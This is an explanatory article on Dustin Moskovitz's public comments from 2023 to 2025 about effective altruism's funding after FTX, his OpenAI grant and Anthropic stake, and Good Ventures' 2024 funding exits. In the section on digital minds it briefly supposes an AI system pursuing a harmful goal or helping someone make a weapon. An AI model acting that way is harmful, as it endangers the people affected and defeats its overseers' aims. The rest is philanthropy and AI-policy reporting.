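# Dustin Moskovitz's public comments on effective altruism and AI safety, 2023 to 2025

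## After FTX: scandal, scrutiny and who should control the money

Dustin Moskovitz is an American entrepreneur who co-founded Facebook and then Asana, which sells software for managing work. He led Asana until 2025, according to his official Open Philanthropy biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*. He and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, founded Good Ventures in 2011 to give away the vast majority of their wealth. In *A Letter From Our Founders*, they say they have given more than $5 billion so far to address problems ranging from malaria to pandemics and powerful AI systems.

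Good Ventures supplies the money. Open Philanthropy looks for promising grants and recommends them to Good Ventures and other donors. It grew out of the couple's early talks with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz sits on its board.

Many of the people and groups who receive this money belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. EA has conferences, charities and a busy web forum, but no membership list. It overlaps with the rationalist community, a network around the website LessWrong whose members have long worried about the dangers of advanced AI.

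For a short time EA had a second donor on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, intended to give away nearly all of a fortune then estimated at $24 billion, and the FTX Future Fund had begun making grants on a large scale. FTX collapsed in November 2022. It had lent customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The Future Fund closed, and Moskovitz and Tuna were again by far the largest donors in the movement. Moskovitz later gave the loss of FTX funding as one reason to spend more on AI risk, and being the near-sole funder became a strain on him.

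Moskovitz joined the arguments that followed mostly through comments on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The forum now labels his old comments "anonymous", but saved copies of his user page show his name above many of them, so matching the text identifies him as the author. This method misses some comments, and most of those it finds can be dated only approximately, from the surrounding thread. In June 2024, under *An update from Good Ventures*, a post about changes in the foundation's giving, he complained that readers kept projecting "PR risk" on to everything he wrote, and said he would rather they "instead used actual quotes".

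### An audit for the remaining donor

The first demand on Moskovitz after FTX collapsed was for scrutiny. Devin Kalish posted a question on the EA Forum, *Should we audit Dustin Moskovitz* (2022), which the forum's *Dustin Moskovitz* topic page dates to 28 November 2022. Kalish thought fraud was unlikely. But Moskovitz was now by far the biggest funder, and if he turned out in five years to be a second Bankman-Fried, EA would look foolish for having skipped an obvious precaution. Kalish considered the objection that an audit would be a double standard, since other movements rarely investigate their patrons, but rejected it because what other movements neglect has no bearing on whether an audit is worth its cost.

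Moskovitz replied within days, by 2 December. He wrote that everyone knew how he had become rich, "in cinematic detail, no less", referring to the film about Facebook's founding. He added that California's tax authority had recently audited his filings for 2016 to 2018, that his own staff ran a rehearsal audit every year, and that Asana, as a public company, published audited accounts. He was "open to" an independent investigator, "but generally skeptical it's actually adding that much".

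A tax audit checks whether someone has declared their income, which was not the problem at FTX. Moskovitz's stronger assurances are that his wealth had a public history and that outsiders regularly inspect the accounts of the company he ran. One commenter under *Should we audit Dustin Moskovitz* found the reply "very reassuring". Another worried that much of EA now depended on the size of one man's fortune from year to year, and asked whether he would mind public forecasts of his net worth and of Open Philanthropy's spending.

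### Who would vote?

By January 2023 the argument had moved from whether the money was sound to who should decide how to spend it. Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic of how EA governs itself, had proposed that the movement make its funding decisions collectively within five years, starting with small amounts in a safe cause area and testing several ways of deciding. *Doing EA Better*, a long reform proposal by a group posting as ConcernedEAs, repeated that aim. It also proposed that donors commit a large share of their wealth to EA bodies or to trusts those bodies controlled, and that Open Philanthropy and the other big funders be broken up within three years.

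*The EA community does not own its donors’ money*, a forum post from that month, opposed these plans, arguing that a foundation may listen to a community's advice without being obliged to give it control of the budget. The author thought Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who then ran Open Philanthropy together, were better judges of grants than almost anyone a lottery might pick, and expected any attempt to coerce donors to scare off new ones. The author saw more community input into EA Funds, a smaller programme that belonged to the movement itself, as a reasonable compromise.

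Moskovitz joined the comments with "a brief word from our sponsors". He wrote that he had "seriously considered this proposal" when he read Cremer's post, but had given it up because he could find no workable way to define the "EA community", a difficulty he called "a complete non-starter". He did not appeal to his rights as owner.

Moskovitz's reasoning started from advice from Justin Rosenstein, his Asana co-founder, who had left to start One Project, a group that came to favour sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lot. Sortition eliminates campaigning, but someone must still decide who is eligible. Moskovitz asked Rosenstein how to decide this for a group like EA. Rosenstein thought it "effectively not possible to do well", except by including everyone in a given place, where people have invested in living, or everyone in the world.

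Moskovitz considered any other boundary "highly vulnerable to corrupt intent or vote brigading". Brigading means sending in a crowd of new voters to swing a result, and with large sums at stake an organised group would have good reason to try it. He thought that charging members dues would not be enough to stop them. His example was the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, where "a hostile takeover almost happened" in San Francisco in 2015, for reasons he said he supported. The case does show that a fee is a weak barrier, but the takeover did not succeed, which a defender of voting could cite in reply.

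Deciding who could vote would also require defining an EA, including whether members must be longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, and whether they must care about animals, and if so about shrimp. Voters would be voting on many of these same questions, and Moskovitz said that answering them first "feels backwards". Separate pools of money for separate worldviews might avoid the problem, but he expected that the pools would have to be so narrow that they defeated the purpose.

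His last point was about what voters would choose. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, gave its top rating to a climate change fund. Moskovitz called this "fairly suggestive evidence" that a more democratic approach "would be dilutive to EA principles", above all to neglectedness, the principle that money goes further where few others are giving. This was the weakest step in his argument. Commenters on *The EA community does not own its donors’ money* pointed out that Giving What We Can had twelve top-rated funds, and that its ratings followed the views of evaluators it trusted. He corrected "the top-rated fund" to "a top-rated fund", but the second objection is more serious, because trusted evaluators' views are poor evidence of how a crowd would vote.

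### Small trials, karma and climate grants

Several people told Moskovitz that he had given up too early. He conceded that his research had been "far too shallow", but still treated Rosenstein's verdict as "a fairly strong prior". The two had worked together for nearly two decades, and Rosenstein had described the problem as a real one rather than one that some work would solve. Moskovitz also could not name a non-territorial democracy that functioned well and did a great deal of good. "A priori, it seems like a great idea, so why is that?" he asked.

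ConcernedEAs asked whether Moskovitz would change his mind if someone solved the problem of defining the electorate. They suggested possible qualifications such as keeping up a giving pledge for some years, working for an EA organisation, building up local groups, donating a set share of income, or taking part in EA conferences. They were not very worried about infiltration, because they thought few people would spend years under cover for a small chance of a seat on a panel that was chosen by lot and settled only broad strategy for part of one fund. They proposed starting with a small trial.

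Moskovitz replied, "Given that your proposal is to start small, why do you need my blessing?" He said that if the idea was good, its supporters could fund it with other EA donors, and that Open Philanthropy might contribute if the resulting grants looked good. He thought the list of qualifications was sensible but "pretty far from a democracy", and added that the smaller the electorate, the more often people who did not want the job would be chosen by lot. In a further reply, probably by Moskovitz although no saved user page confirms it, the writer said that a trial's grants would have to look better in advance than Open Philanthropy's own. The writer did not expect that, and so would not "pre-commit large dollars to such an experiment".

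This position is consistent for a donor who wants to do the most good. But the invitation was less open than it sounds, because FTX's collapse had just removed the largest alternative source of funds. Not everyone wanted even a small trial. One commenter in *The EA community does not own its donors' money* predicted arguments over who counted as an EA, including whether Bankman-Fried could vote from prison, and feared that voting rights would turn into official membership.

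Another suggestion was to weight votes by karma, the points that forum users earn when others vote for what they write. Its proposer thought this "semi democratic" and fairly safe from takeover, but did not believe that the forum would make better decisions than Open Philanthropy, and offered to bet on it. The forum would vote on a slate of grants each year, and its choices would be compared with Open Philanthropy's five years later. Others objected that new users could cheat by voting for one another in bulk. They also said that if each point of karma directed $10, a bright student who cared about the climate could earn perhaps 40 to 60 points an hour by pretending to be an EA.

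Moskovitz wrote that giving formal weight to the opinions of high-karma users was "not crazy to me", and he was "open-minded" about whether a chosen council with time to deliberate could do better than Open Philanthropy. He liked the idea that each council might set new rules for choosing the next, which would make the system harder to game. But he thought each safeguard increased trust by making the system less democratic, and "if you walk all the way along that path you get to institutions". When someone asked him to explore the points in between, he answered that the movement was already somewhere along the path and that he preferred to judge particular changes on their merits.

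People proposed many specific changes. A user called NegativeNuno argued that people should be able to bet against Open Philanthropy's grants and strategy, and that it should give budgets to many independent grantmakers, as the Future Fund had done. NegativeNuno complained that to influence its decisions, one had to move to the San Francisco area and befriend its staff. NegativeNuno called this complaint a caricature, but it describes informal access, which is the practical alternative to voting.

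The manager of the climate fund also wrote in, arguing that neglectedness is a guide to where money does the most good rather than a goal in itself. The manager said that governments and donors spend so much on climate, and so predictably favour the same approaches, that a little advocacy to redirect the spending can achieve a lot. Open Philanthropy had recently awarded $10 million to a group working on renewable energy in Southeast Asia. Moskovitz replied that one can make such an argument "for almost any cause area", that he had looked for such openings himself and grown more sceptical, and that the benefits of cleaner air were a large part of the case for the award. When pressed for consistency, he agreed that other climate grants could meet Open Philanthropy's standard ("Absolutely, I agree they can") and asked to see the fund's cost-effectiveness estimates. Given that concession, the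 fund's popularity alone no longer shows that voters would choose badly.

Moskovitz discussed sharing control of the money with a colleague, evidently Berger, since he addressed him as "Alexander" and spoke of deferring to him. Berger could see why more people should take part in decisions, for instance through forecasting tournaments, but not why democracy should be limited to a self-selected group, since the usual arguments for it would give a much wider public a say. Moskovitz agreed, and wondered about a narrower remedy, such as an appeals board for conflicts of interest and claims of retaliation. Formal power would stay with Open Philanthropy, which would have "strong soft reasons for wanting to defer". He said his interest in sharing control had been "quite selfish", because "I don't like having the responsibility". He felt this even though he left most of the choices to Berger, and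 he noted that leaving them to someone else was also a decision.

In the same thread, a commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, argued instead that part of the money was not simply Moskovitz's to share. Many people, the commenter said, had given up lucrative careers to do EA work on the understanding that those who earned money would fund it, so they had a real claim on the funds. That claim would be in proportion to the good they had done, which would make the division far from democratic. Others saw no sign that anyone had ever made this bargain. One added that it fitted Bankman-Fried, whose business had started with a lot of help from EA, much better than Moskovitz, who had made his fortune without any.

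### The next scandal

In 2023, before 24 October, Moskovitz also posted two lines that were most likely options for readers to vote on. The first was that "my friends are less receptive to EA since the crisis", and that the reason seemed to be "multiple scandals/storylines from recent months, rather than FTX itself". The second attributed the same change to FTX. In another comment, apparently from the same thread, he mentions a "sub-poll". The two lines are therefore weak evidence of what his own friends thought.

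In February 2024 a forum user posted a link to an essay by Moskovitz, and a reader objected that it left out something crucial about FTX: besides the failings of individuals, the community and its processes had failed to notice and correct the problem. Moskovitz answered that he did not have much to say about that. If another major donor appeared with "a more mysterious financial background than mine", he wrote, then "we should totally pressure them to undergo an audit!" But he doubted that the next scandal would take that form. He thought the real problem had been "the lack of smoking guns". Without one, he wrote, it is very hard to remove a powerful person, and he cited Elon Musk and Sam Altman. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and taken him back within days. Moskovitz therefore predicted that "we will again fail to identify and correct possible scandals",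 in EA or in any other movement, and he wanted people to be prepared for this so that they would not see it as "a fatally damning tragedy".

This is hard to fault as a forecast, but its account of FTX is open to challenge because it assumes that people looked for evidence and found none. Ozzie Gooen, a longtime member of the EA community, wrote in March 2025 that, as far as he could tell, nobody had been responsible for vetting FTX. His comments appeared in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a forum thread he began in 2020. Gooen had assumed that EA's leaders had vetted the Future Fund, but he later learned that Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept its distance, partly because it regarded the fund as a competitor. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the obvious other candidate to do the vetting, took FTX's money and had once had Bankman-Fried on its board.

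Some people were suspicious before the collapse. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that EA leaders had been repeatedly warned about Bankman-Fried years earlier. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, has written that he felt intimidated and kept his concerns about FTX from a wider audience, which he counts among "the worst mistakes of my career". This evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that the community had doubts it could have collected and pursued, through an audit of donors or by other means.

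Moskovitz returned to the matter in a reply to Gooen on 14 March 2025. He wrote that people wanted Open Philanthropy to be accountable to the community, but that it was also "pretty dang hard to have the community be accountable to OP". He said Open Philanthropy could withhold money after the fact, but that this would badly damage its reputation. It could not "get SBF to not do podcasts". Gooen replied that most EAs would never have held Open Philanthropy responsible for Bankman-Fried's public appearances. Gooen had asked who should have checked the fund, but Moskovitz's examples were about whom a funder can restrain.

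## AI risk and the AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and his own priorities

With FTX's money gone, Moskovitz had to decide how much more to spend on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In a 2023 forum comment, he wrote that "we're currently underfunding x-risk even without longtermism math". He said the view was "mostly shared" by the four people who had always made the decision together: himself, Tuna and two colleagues, evidently Karnofsky and Berger.

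The "math" is the usual longtermist argument for such spending, which counts everyone who might live in the future. If trillions of people could one day exist, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs almost any other good deed. Moskovitz's claim did not rely on this argument, which many people distrust because it depends on enormous and unknowable numbers. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 of them on average. If that costs little enough, the spending is worthwhile for their sake alone.

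He thought the budget was too small both because FTX's money was lost and because, over about five years, he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. This change matters more if one sets future generations aside, because more of the victims of an earlier catastrophe would be people already alive. He said they had not spent their full theoretical budget the year before, so he expected spending to rise. He also hoped to find other large funders.

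By early March 2023 Karnofsky had decided to step down as co-leader of Open Philanthropy and work on AI directly. Moskovitz said he was "excited and frankly somewhat relieved". He agreed with a forum user that Karnofsky's old job had given him a lot of leverage over AI safety, but thought people with such deep knowledge were urgently needed and in "shockingly short supply".

### The grant to OpenAI

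Open Philanthropy's most disputed AI grant dates from 2017, when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The grant came with a board seat. Karnofsky held the seat until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI later released ChatGPT and became one of the companies racing to build more powerful AI, so forum users asked whether the grant had done more good than harm.

Moskovitz thought the question wrongly assumed that the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. After reviewing messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money and set up its for-profit company earlier than it did in 2019, or its other donors might have given more. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up at "effectively 0%".

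That figure is reliable, but OpenAI was already running when the grant arrived. A critic in the thread asked whether, without the $30 million, OpenAI would have had results good enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion before its money ran out. Moskovitz objected that this treated success as all or nothing. If the grant mattered, he replied, OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million without it, at any valuation, to keep going until it had a more impressive model. It could also, in theory, have drawn on "up to $1B" from its original funders, who included Elon Musk.

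The critic answered that cutting-edge research is unpredictable, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winner, meaning a hugely impressive AI model. A $30 million grant buys thirty draws, which all fail with probability 0.99^30, or 74%, leaving a 26% chance of at least one winner. But if others have already paid for N draws, the grant makes a difference only when all of those fail, so it adds 0.99^N × (1 − 0.99^30) to the chance of success. With $100 million from elsewhere, the grant raises the chance from 63% to 73%, a gain of about 9.5 percentage points. With $1 billion from elsewhere, it adds about a thousandth of a percentage point.

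The numbers were only illustrative, and the critic accepted that the gain would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money, so the dispute depends on how much other funding it could have had. Moskovitz would be right if the $1 billion he cites had been available, but donors who pledged "up to" that sum might have paid less.

Moskovitz called the urn "a bad analogy". He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that was a pure research lab for most of its life, and had watched it raise many rounds of funding. Each round required smaller milestones and someone "getting excited about the story". This is evidence that investors will keep a lab going without a breakthrough, but one company is a small sample, and a lab that can always find investors may still do less research with less money.

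Moskovitz also hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating", and was "quite skeptical" that the grant had sped things up. His account of what would have happened without the grant gives this some support, because it implies that the grant delayed the search for investors and the creation of the for-profit company. But the grant would also have paid for research in the meantime, so its net effect on the pace of AI is unclear.

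The board seat was the other possible restraint. Moskovitz said that such seats were normal for major backers of a young organisation, and that Altman's attitude had been "we'd love to have you. no worries if not". That suggests OpenAI did not badly need the money, which supports his argument about the grant's effect. It also means the grant's benefit depends on what Karnofsky did with the seat. Moskovitz said Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but admitted that it is "pretty tough" to establish what difference any one board member makes.

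### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Many people who worried about AI supported the new company on the understanding that it would not speed up the race.

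Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, and some people thought they were the best available. LessWrong users then quoted Moskovitz as saying that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told him of a commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability available at a given time. The original statement was later taken down. It survives in other people's quotations, and one LessWrong user recalls seeing it before it was removed.

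Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a similar account. He had discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022 and came away believing that the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell access only to its second-best ones. He expected it to wait for someone else to move before catching up, and so stay relevant without driving the race. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude had fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

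Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had a different impression. Before joining, he had tried to understand the company's strategy and never took it to mean that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art. He remembered a vaguer strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for safety research. He said the strategy had since become more definite with the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied building and releasing stronger models to safety measures.

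These accounts conflict only in part. Gwern and Hubinger both expected Anthropic to build very capable models, but they differ over whether a rule limited what it would release. Moskovitz's recollection is specifically about launches. It is also doubtful whether Claude 3 broke such a rule, since one participant thought it had not advanced the frontier meaningfully, and possibly not at all.

Another LessWrong user later put the question to several Anthropic employees. Some told him that this had never been an explicit commitment, only "our de facto strategic priorities at the time". He listed possible explanations:

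- Moskovitz and Gwern read too much into what Amodei said.
- Amodei communicated poorly.
- Amodei changed his mind.
- Amodei chose open-ended words that would reassure a major backer without binding the company.
- Amodei lied to them.
- Amodei was confusing himself.

He thought that even poor communication would be serious, because Anthropic was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology and had misled an important backer. Someone else suggested that until mid-2022 Anthropic had intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, and that it had changed course around the time ChatGPT came out.

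Two people independently remembered similar assurances, which is fair evidence that Amodei said something of the kind but much weaker evidence that he made a promise. Gwern himself described an impression of a policy, and a company can change a policy without breaking its word. But if Anthropic did change its policy, Moskovitz seems not to have known, although he was an investor and Amodei had discussed the matter with him.

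Anthropic's launches now show no sign of such a limit, and by late 2026 its public models were among the most capable in the world. Its filing for a stock market listing described a culture in which frontier capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be the most careful.

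Anthropic still says it holds back in some ways. Amodei said in October 2026 that it had delayed its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). A month earlier he had urged slower AI development, with support from Altman and Musk (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). On the day of the company's listing in November, he compared the possible pace of progress to driving at 200 miles an hour and suggested going at 90 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The Mythos delay resembles what Gwern remembered in that the company built a model well before releasing it. But in Gwern's version Anthropic would have waited for a competitor, whereas Amodei gives safety as the reason.

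### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, according to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. The site's rough estimate of his stake is 0.8% to 2.5%, worth $4.8 billion to $14.9 billion at Anthropic's March 2026 valuation. It also reports that he and Tuna moved $500 million of the shares into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. The couple cannot profit from shares the non-profit owns, but people who depend on its grants may still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

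Some critics have emphasised this second interest. In September 2026 Bass (2026), a hostile commentator on X, claimed that Anthropic shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argued that this meant METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not judge Anthropic independently and was "on Anthropic's payroll". That charge goes further than his own account, in which the money from the shares passes through a foundation and other organisations before it reaches METR.

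Less hostile observers have raised a similar worry. A newcomer to AI safety wrote on LessWrong that they had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to campaign for AI safety policies because it feared the effect on Anthropic. This account is second-hand, but there are other ties to the AI companies besides the shares. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Asana built its AI features with help from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Moskovitz has said that the top two AI labs are Asana customers.

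The fullest defence of investing came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also backed Anthropic early. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that Moskovitz's was similar in practice. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so turning them down would not stop them. He also argued that his giving rises with his wealth, and that the world needs it most if AI advances quickly, which is when the shares would do best. Tallinn conceded that investors who cared about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

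Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk, and he feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said. Tallinn's argument explains why a donor might want the shares, but a donor who gains when one company does well may still find it harder to judge that company.

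There is some evidence that the money has not silenced people who work on AI safety. Nolan reports that prominent figures in the field openly broke with Anthropic before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". But this would weaken Bass's charge only if these critics relied on Good Ventures for money.

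Moskovitz also faces the charge that he helped start the AI race. One commenter on *Americans for Moskovitz*, a LessWrong post, wrote that Anthropic would probably not exist without him and that he had also funded OpenAI early. In reply, another commenter defended his concern about AI, calling him the largest funder of AI safety in history and pointing out that he had signed a 2023 statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety. This commenter did not dispute the effect of his early funding. Tallinn's claim that others would have replaced the money answers the charge more directly, and Moskovitz had made the same kind of argument about OpenAI.

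### Leaving Asana

In a Stratechery interview recorded on 10 October 2025, *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz told Ben Thompson why he had given up running Asana, where he remained chairman. Much of the reason was personal. He said he was an introvert who had never meant to manage people, and after 13 years he found the job "quite exhausting". His philanthropy had also grown more complex and more urgent. He expected advanced AI soon, and he had not had time to pursue his disagreements with Open Philanthropy's programme officers. When Thompson suggested that he wanted a more direct hand in the work, Moskovitz said AI was "probably the prime driver".

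He had not always taken the danger seriously. He had invested in AI since 2012, but when people around EA warned him about it, he thought "that's sci-fi". He assumed that developers would keep powerful systems off the internet and switch them off if anything went wrong. In practice, he told Thompson, connecting AI to the internet was "the very first thing we do". Even around the time of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019, he had predicted that such systems could not do mathematics and would never scale. When he later reviewed these predictions, he found he had been "totally wrong". This fits his 2023 comment that he had come to expect advanced AI sooner.

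Thompson asked whether it was awkward to push AI at Asana while funding AI safety. "Superficially, yes," Moskovitz replied. He expected "something pretty bad" to happen with AI and thought the backlash would hurt both Asana and the AI labs, so moving more slowly was in their interest. He was less comfortable about Anthropic, where he was a board observer, and about his early support for OpenAI. He said that anyone who helps create new AI capabilities may be creating dangerous ones, and that even research into how models work carries that risk. He said he didn't "feel super resolved on" this.

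He was also less sure here than he had been on the forum. He said researchers had worried less that GPT-2 would take over than that its release was "the starting gun" for a race. OpenAI announced GPT-2 about two years after the $30 million grant. The timing makes it harder to believe that taking part in OpenAI slowed things down, though it does not show that the grant paid for GPT-2.

Thompson thought many early safety proposals had ignored competition. He found it more plausible that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, and argued that the Biden administration had damaged relations with China by acting as if powerful AI were imminent. Moskovitz had spent more than $50 million to help elect Joe Biden, and the stated purpose of a later meeting between the two was AI safety. He told Thompson that "we certainly were involved" in restrictions on chip exports, and accepted that people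 could reasonably disagree about them. He thought powerful AI might arrive soon and that this possibility was reason enough to act, but said "I don't know what's going to happen". He thought most of the other policy work he had funded had achieved nothing, and answered "Can we have one first?" when people complained about a patchwork of AI regulations.

Moskovitz said that only a particular subgroup of EAs wanted to pause AI development and that he had not signed the letter calling for a pause. The defender under *Americans for Moskovitz* says he has commented favourably on Bluesky about a pause. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can favour a pause in some circumstances without endorsing that letter.

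His views on how quickly AI will change the world depend on how far ahead he is looking. His comments about the next few years were much like the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that AI's effects will arrive gradually as people and organisations adapt. Moskovitz told Thompson that companies buy chatbot licences their staff never use, and that they replace support workers with bots only to find that the bots work 60% of the time. His longer-term view differed from the essay's. When Thompson asked whether superintelligent AI might spread slowly because people did not use it, Moskovitz said he was "on the overwhelming force side" and did not know whether capitalism would still exist.

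## The 2024 withdrawal from some funding areas and his reasons for it

In June 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna narrowed the range of causes they funded. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not close any whole programme, and it expected to keep increasing its giving in the areas it already supported, but by default it would take on no new causes in the near term.

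The foundation said that it had expanded quickly, that every new cause took its leaders "significant time and energy", and that it had not planned for this. It now wanted a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders were "more bought in" on. It accepted that it was very likely passing up good opportunities, and stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy.

Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the announcement on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024. He apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and described such heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk. His staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. A forum user asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective. Berger replied that staff had never been able to make grants on their own authority.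 When Habryka pressed him, he agreed that a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants might now be out of reach, but said it was a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge".

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Neither organisation published a list of the exits. The list people usually repeat comes from a forum user, who named wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds (possible AI systems whose interests might matter morally) and gene editing. The user thought the list was nearly complete for animals but knew less about other fields, and did not know whether the exit extended to gene editing for human benefit, such as work against malaria.

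Berger himself had confirmed that Good Ventures would not fund work on digital minds, but he described it as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore. Good Ventures had therefore declined to enter the area rather than withdrawn from it. According to another reply in the thread, the farm animal budget would stay the same size, with the money moving to other work on farm animals.

Grantees later confirmed much of the animal part of the list. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum question from late 2024, someone from the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and that this funding had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. The writer suspected that the group had also lost significant funding for research on digital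 sentience, but called this speculative. The Shrimp Welfare Project reported that Open Philanthropy supplied 80% to 90% of its funding.

A cut that was small for the donor could therefore be very large for the recipient. Wild Animal Initiative, which studies how to improve the lives of wild animals, got about half its budget from Open Philanthropy, $2 million a year until June 2026. One of its staff wrote in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* that The Navigation Fund, a new foundation, had made a non-binding commitment to support the affected animal grantees through 2026. For Wild Animal Initiative this meant about $1 million, or six more months at the old rate. It still expected to cut its grants to academic researchers by 50% to 80%.

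The lack of a list made it harder for other donors to step in, although Good Ventures hoped they would. Moskovitz said he was holding back details because people used additional information as "additional attack surface area". He later explained that he meant attacks from EAs, who were arguing with him in private messages and on the forum about where he had drawn the lines. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. Holding back details may have saved him some arguments. He understood that Berger and his colleagues were already talking to some potential donors, which would have helped the donors they knew about.

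### Costs other than money

Moskovitz's main argument was that a grant takes attention and energy from its funder as well as money, causes stress, and brings responsibility and political exposure. He considered these other demands "more finite than capital". He wrote that while Good Ventures was expanding, its capital had felt almost infinite, and "we assumed all the other inputs were ~infinite too".

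Moskovitz gave two examples of these non-monetary burdens. One was anxiety about "potential retribution from our national political work", which he described as "a stressful side hustle". He put up with the anxiety because he believed in that work. The other was insect welfare. He had thought about it for a long time and might still be persuaded, but he lacked the same conviction, and he worried about what the effort could have done for chickens, cows or pigs. He wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to "take the wheel". The sums were small, but the number of small areas like this was growing, and each took some of his energy.

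Moskovitz's insect example is partly about money. If the farm animal budget is fixed, a dollar for insects is a dollar less for chickens. He also describes the strain of answering for a choice he does not fully believe in. He had deferred to others on such choices "for a really long time, until it became too much".

Moskovitz thought that research into digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious) encouraged the idea that AI safety is about "Terminator scenarios", in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on people. He considered this only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI system does not have to be conscious to help someone make a weapon or to pursue a harmful goal. If people associated the whole field with conscious robots, his other AI safety grants might become harder to defend.

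The argument is easier to follow with numbers. Those in this table are invented, and the units of attention and of good are arbitrary.

| Invented example | Cost | Attention | Good done | Good per $1 million | Good per unit of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | $2 million | 10 units | 20 units | 10 | 2 |
| Grant B | $10 million | 5 units | 60 units | 6 | 12 |

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and 50 units of attention, and can make as many grants of two kinds as those allow. Each A grant costs $2 million, takes 10 units of attention and does 20 units of good. Each B grant costs $10 million, takes at most 5 units of attention and does 60 units of good. A grants therefore do more good per dollar, and B grants do more good per unit of attention. If the foundation makes only A grants, it runs out of attention after five, having spent $10 million and done 100 units of good.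 If it makes only B grants, it can afford ten and does 600 units of good. With 500 units of attention, it could make fifty A grants and do 1,000 units of good. Moskovitz was in effect saying that Good Ventures had been choosing grants as if it had 500 units of attention when it had 50.

One commenter asked why digital minds should get more attention than technical research on AI safety. Moskovitz answered that he spent some energy on almost every cause, and that without conviction this was "a harder expenditure". On this view, the attention a grant takes depends on who funds it. If a donor who already believed in grant A needed only one unit of attention for it, A would do 20 units of good per unit of attention and would beat grant B. This is a good reason to hand causes over to people who care about them. But the argument is hard to check, because only the funder knows how much a grant wears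 on him, and he could use it to defend dropping almost anything.

### The quarrel over "PR risk"

Many readers did not accept this explanation. One thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism and asked why Good Ventures did not admit that some causes had failed to convince it. Habryka suggested that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the work was valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also guessed that the couple had strong opinions about anything that might damage their reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them more problems.

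Moskovitz rejected the suggestion that he saw no value in the work, saying he generally believed the areas "are all valuable (in expectation anyway)". But he called the guess about reputation and weirdness "basically right", and added that the harm was to "the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". He gave the Terminator example in the same comment. Readers concluded that the exits were about public relations and argued with him on that basis. He then took back his agreement in a note saying that what he thought he was affirming "seems to be universally misunderstood by readers".

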